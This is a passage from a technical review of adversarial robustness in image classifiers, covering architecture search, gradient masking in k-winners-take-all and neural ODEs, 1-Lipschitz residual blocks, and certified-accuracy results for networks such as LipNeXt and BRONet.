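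Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, measured 0.31 percent accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-50 under a version of AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

Jung and colleagues conclude from 408 networks that careful design can double a network's robustness without adding parameters. Each network's cells contain exactly two 3-by-3 convolutions and no 1-by-1 convolutions. Mean accuracy under attack ranged from 21 to 40 percent across these networks, and most of the 20 best placed the two convolutions one after the other. But the mean covers all the attacks and budgets, including 0.1/255, which is less than one level of a pixel value, so much of that accuracy must come from attacks that any real defence would easily withstand.

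Without adversarial training, the rankings also vary between datasets. Under the stronger attacks, the designs' accuracy on one dataset had almost no correlation with their accuracy on another, and sometimes the correlation was negative. After adversarial training, the same designs ranked similarly on all three datasets. The differences between networks without adversarial training may therefore have little to do with any lasting property of the design.

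### NERO-Net before and after adversarial training

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, argue that studies such as Shihua Huang and colleagues' can't isolate the effect of a design, because every network in them has had adversarial training. Their own search leaves it out. It starts from NSGA-Net, a network from an earlier evolutionary search, and repeatedly mutates its layers and connections. Each candidate trains on clean images for 10 to 30 minutes and then faces FGSM at 8/255. The search prefers candidates with a high value of

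$$F = \frac{17\,C A}{C + 16 A}$$

where C is clean accuracy and A is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. This is a weighted harmonic mean in which clean accuracy counts 16 times as much as A. The best candidate had C = 87.5 percent and A = 33.3 percent, which gives F = 0.80.

Valentim and colleagues chose FGSM partly because a stronger attack would have reduced every candidate's accuracy to near zero, leaving the search unable to rank them. This is evidence that these designs are not robust without adversarial training.

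They then trained the winner and NSGA-Net ten times each, with ordinary training and with seven-step PGD. Their tables report A, which leaves out images that the network misclassifies without an attack. The table below shows robust accuracy over all test images, which is A multiplied by clean accuracy.

| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy (%) | NSGA-Net, ordinary | NERO-Net, ordinary | NSGA-Net, adversarial | NERO-Net, adversarial |
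|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.6 | 93.5 | 84.9 | 84.1 |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 38.0 | 44.8 | 55.1 | 50.5 |
| PGD-20, 8/255 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 43.1 | 37.6 |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | not given | not given | 40.0 | 34.0 |
| PGD-20, L2 radius 0.5 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 54.7 | 61.2 |
| Two AutoAttack attacks, L2 radius 0.5 | not given | not given | 51.6 | 59.7 |

With ordinary training, NERO-Net's lead of 6.8 points under FGSM disappears under PGD-20. With adversarial training, it is 6 points less robust than the network the search started from, although it has eight times as many parameters. (The paper's abstract gives its overall accuracy under AutoAttack as up to 40 percent, but that figure is A. The overall accuracy is 34 percent.)

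Valentim and colleagues suggest that the shared training recipe suits the smaller network better, which is plausible given how much recipes have mattered elsewhere. The L2 results are more encouraging. After adversarial training, NERO-Net leads by 8 points against L2 attacks, even though neither the search nor the training used them. With only one pair of networks, we can't tell whether the search or the extra size caused this lead.

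### Activations and solvers that hide the gradient

Papers on other designs reported much higher robustness without adversarial training, but later tests traced it to gradient masking. The clearest case is k-winners-take-all, an activation function from *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019). It replaces ReLU, keeping only the k largest values in a whole layer and setting the rest to zero.

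Suppose a layer outputs 3.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 0.5, and k is 2. The activation passes on 3.0, 2.1, 0 and 0. If a small change to the image raises the third value to 2.2, the activation passes on 3.0, 0, 2.2 and 0, so two values jump by more than 2. The gradient at the original image does not predict these jumps, because the third unit had no influence until its value exceeded the second. Over many layers, such jumps make the gradient nearly useless to PGD.

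The designers intended the gradient masking and hoped it would be harder to get around than earlier forms, since they knew of no smooth function that an attacker could use as a stand-in. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-evaluated the design because it contradicted the view that masking is a fundamental flaw. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that white-box attacks succeeded against it by estimating the gradient more carefully. The jumps hide adversarial examples from an attack without removing them, and could create more, since a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the output.

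Neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs) are a less deliberate case. They are close relatives of residual networks. A residual block adds F(x) to its input once, while a neural ODE lets the representation h change continuously:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = F(h, t)$$

A numerical solver then integrates this equation from the input to the output. A residual block corresponds to one solver step of length 1.

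*On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2019) found that neural ODEs were more robust than ordinary convolutional networks to both random noise and adversarial examples, and called this robustness intrinsic. *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) claimed that neural ODEs were also more robust than networks trained with three kinds of adversarial training.

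*Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) introduces a neural ODE with provably stable dynamics. With ordinary training, it resisted PGD about as well as the best defences, with no loss of clean accuracy. The paper attributes this resistance to the solver. Many solvers adapt their step size to the input, which disturbs the gradients that PGD relies on. The CW attack and an attack that uses no gradients still worked.

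The diagnosis covers solvers with adaptive steps, so it doesn't settle every earlier claim about neural ODEs. But it shows that provably stable dynamics don't guarantee a stable classification.

### A recent claim for oscillating units

Habibi and colleagues make the most ambitious recent claim, that their network reached 76.6 percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without adversarial training, compared with 73.7 percent for the adversarially trained WRN-94-16. Its units are oscillators, vectors of length 1 with few components, which rotate and pull on their neighbours over a few steps. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another and then learns the classes from clean images.

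The two figures come from different tests. The oscillators start in random positions, which makes the network ineligible for RobustBench, so Habibi and colleagues tested it with a version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over 20 random starts.

Square Attack left accuracy at 81.8 percent, which is reassuring because it should be weaker than the gradient attacks. But PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 cut accuracy to 70.6 percent, 6 points lower than the white-box attack did, even though they used no information about the oscillating network. The white-box attack therefore missed many adversarial examples, and true robust accuracy can't be much above 71 percent. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower accuracy further.

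The effect of the oscillators' dimension is also suspicious. Replacing two-dimensional oscillators with four-dimensional ones raises clean accuracy from 86.8 to 92.1 percent but lowers robust accuracy from the level described above to 0.03 percent. Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two dimensions couple the units so tightly that an attacker can't shift them separately. The same pattern would also appear if two-dimensional oscillators merely made the gradients harder for an attacker to use. An independent team would need to attack the network with methods designed for it before the claim could be established.

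### Residual blocks that cannot amplify a change

A design can avoid this uncertainty if its robustness follows from a proof. The usual method is to build the network from 1-Lipschitz layers, which have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the L2 norm. These layers never increase the distance between two inputs, so a stack of them doesn't either. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, and so is a linear layer if the largest singular value of its weight matrix is at most 1. Hanxun Huang and colleagues used the Lipschitz constant to explain the results of adversarial training, whereas here the designer limits it in advance.

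An ordinary residual block breaks the rule even when its convolutions obey it, because the shortcut and the branch F can each pass on the full change and so double it. The simplest remedy is to average the two:

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(x + F(x)\big)$$

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses the general form of this rule, dividing a sum of N outputs by N. An ImageNet network in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) instead learns how to mix the shortcut and the branch under the same constraint.

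Wherever F outputs zero, the averaging block halves every distance, and later layers can't undo this. Ten such blocks in a row would shrink the differences between classes about a thousandfold.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe a block called CPL that keeps the shortcut at full strength:

$$y = x - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\, W^{\top} \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

Here ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. The block uses the same weights twice, first applying W to the input and then using its transpose to compute the correction. For a single-number input with W = 1 and b = 0, the block computes x − 2 max(x, 0), which equals −|x|. The inputs 2 and 3 become −2 and −3, still 1 apart, while −2 and 3 become −2 and −3, so their distance shrinks from 5 to 1. If the minus sign were a plus, the block would triple every positive input.

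The same holds in any number of dimensions. Let d be the difference between two inputs and s the resulting difference between the ReLU outputs. The squared distance between the block's outputs is

$$\|d\|^2 - \frac{4}{\|W\|^2}\, s^{\top} W d + \frac{4}{\|W\|^4}\,\|W^{\top} s\|^2$$

ReLU never reverses or enlarges a difference, so sᵀWd is at least ‖s‖², and the middle term subtracts at least 4‖s‖²/‖W‖². The last term adds at most that amount, because Wᵀ can't stretch s by more than a factor of ‖W‖, so the result is never larger than ‖d‖². A later block, SLL, scales each hidden unit separately instead of dividing them all by the same number.

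Transformers are harder to constrain. Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because the input determines the weights that the layer applies to it. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### From the margin to a certified radius

Once the Lipschitz constant L is known, the scores from a single pass through the network give a certificate. Let M be the margin, the gap between the highest class score and the second highest. An attack that moves the image by a distance r moves the whole list of scores by at most Lr. The most efficient way to close the gap is to lower the top score and raise its rival by equal amounts, Lr/√2 each, which reduces the margin by √2 Lr. The predicted class therefore can't change as long as

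$$r < \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

If a 1-Lipschitz network gives an image scores of 1.1 for cat, 0.7 for dog and 0.1 for truck, the margin between the top two scores is 0.4 and the certified radius is 0.4/√2 = 0.283, or about 72/255. If the Lipschitz constant L were 10, the same scores would give a certified radius of only about 7/255. An ordinary network may have far larger margins, but they don't guarantee robustness without a useful limit on L.

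Wrong answers can have certificates too, so certified accuracy counts only correctly classified images.

Training needs no adversarial images, but it must produce wide margins. A 1-Lipschitz network trained only to classify correctly has valid certificates, but their radii are close to zero. Brau and colleagues describe a loss that penalises any margin below √2 Lε, where ε is the desired radius, so the perturbation budget still influences training.

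### The best certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracy in most of its comparisons with other Lipschitz networks. The network mixes channels with orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances, and shifts some channels sideways by one position so that neighbouring parts of the image can interact. It has no convolutions, and its blocks have no shortcut, so it is not a residual network in the usual sense. The table compares it with CPL, SLL and BRONet, which is a convolutional network with orthogonal layers.

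| CIFAR-10 | Parameters (millions) | Generated images | Clean (%) | Certified at L2 36/255 (%) | 72/255 (%) | 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 236 | No | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| SLL | 236 | No | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| BRONet | 68 | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| SLL | 83 | Yes | 85.6 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 53.3 |
| BRONet | 68 | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
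| LipNeXt | 256 | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Data matters here as much as it does in adversarial training. Adding images from a diffusion model to the training data raises BRONet's certified accuracy by 8 to 12 points and reduces the lead of the newer design, LipNeXt. At 108/255, LipNeXt leads by 3.4 points when the two models are similar in size and train without generated images. With generated images, it leads by only 1.3 points, even though it has more than seven times as many parameters as BRONet.

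Randomised smoothing can certify more images at about this radius, but the guarantee is only statistical. Sehwag and colleagues' dense WRN-28-4, trained with extra images, reached 63.3 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 110/255.

On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt has 2 billion parameters and certifies 41.2 percent of images at a radius of 36/255. At a radius of 1 it certifies 22.4 percent, compared with 14.2 percent for the older LiResNet. At 36/255, the gain over BRONet is 3.6 points when neither network uses generated images, but BRONet with generated images reaches 40.7 percent with 86 million parameters. The balance between depth and width mattered little. In tests of 1-billion-parameter networks on 400 ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 stayed between 28.6 and 30.0 percent as depth rose from 8 to 128 layers.

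These figures are lower bounds on robust accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable with the upper bounds from AutoAttack at 8/255. The two budgets also allow different changes. An L2 attacker with a radius of 108/255 can change one pixel value by 108 levels, which the L-infinity budget forbids, but can't change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels each. That would move the image an L2 distance of √3072 × 8/255, or about 443/255, which is about four times the largest radius in the table.

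In the other direction, an L2 certificate with radius 108/255 covers every L-infinity attack up to about 1.9/255, and one with radius 36/255 covers attacks only up to 0.65/255. For 224 by 224 ImageNet pictures, even a radius of 1 covers L-infinity attacks only up to about 0.66/255, roughly a sixth of the usual budget of 4/255.
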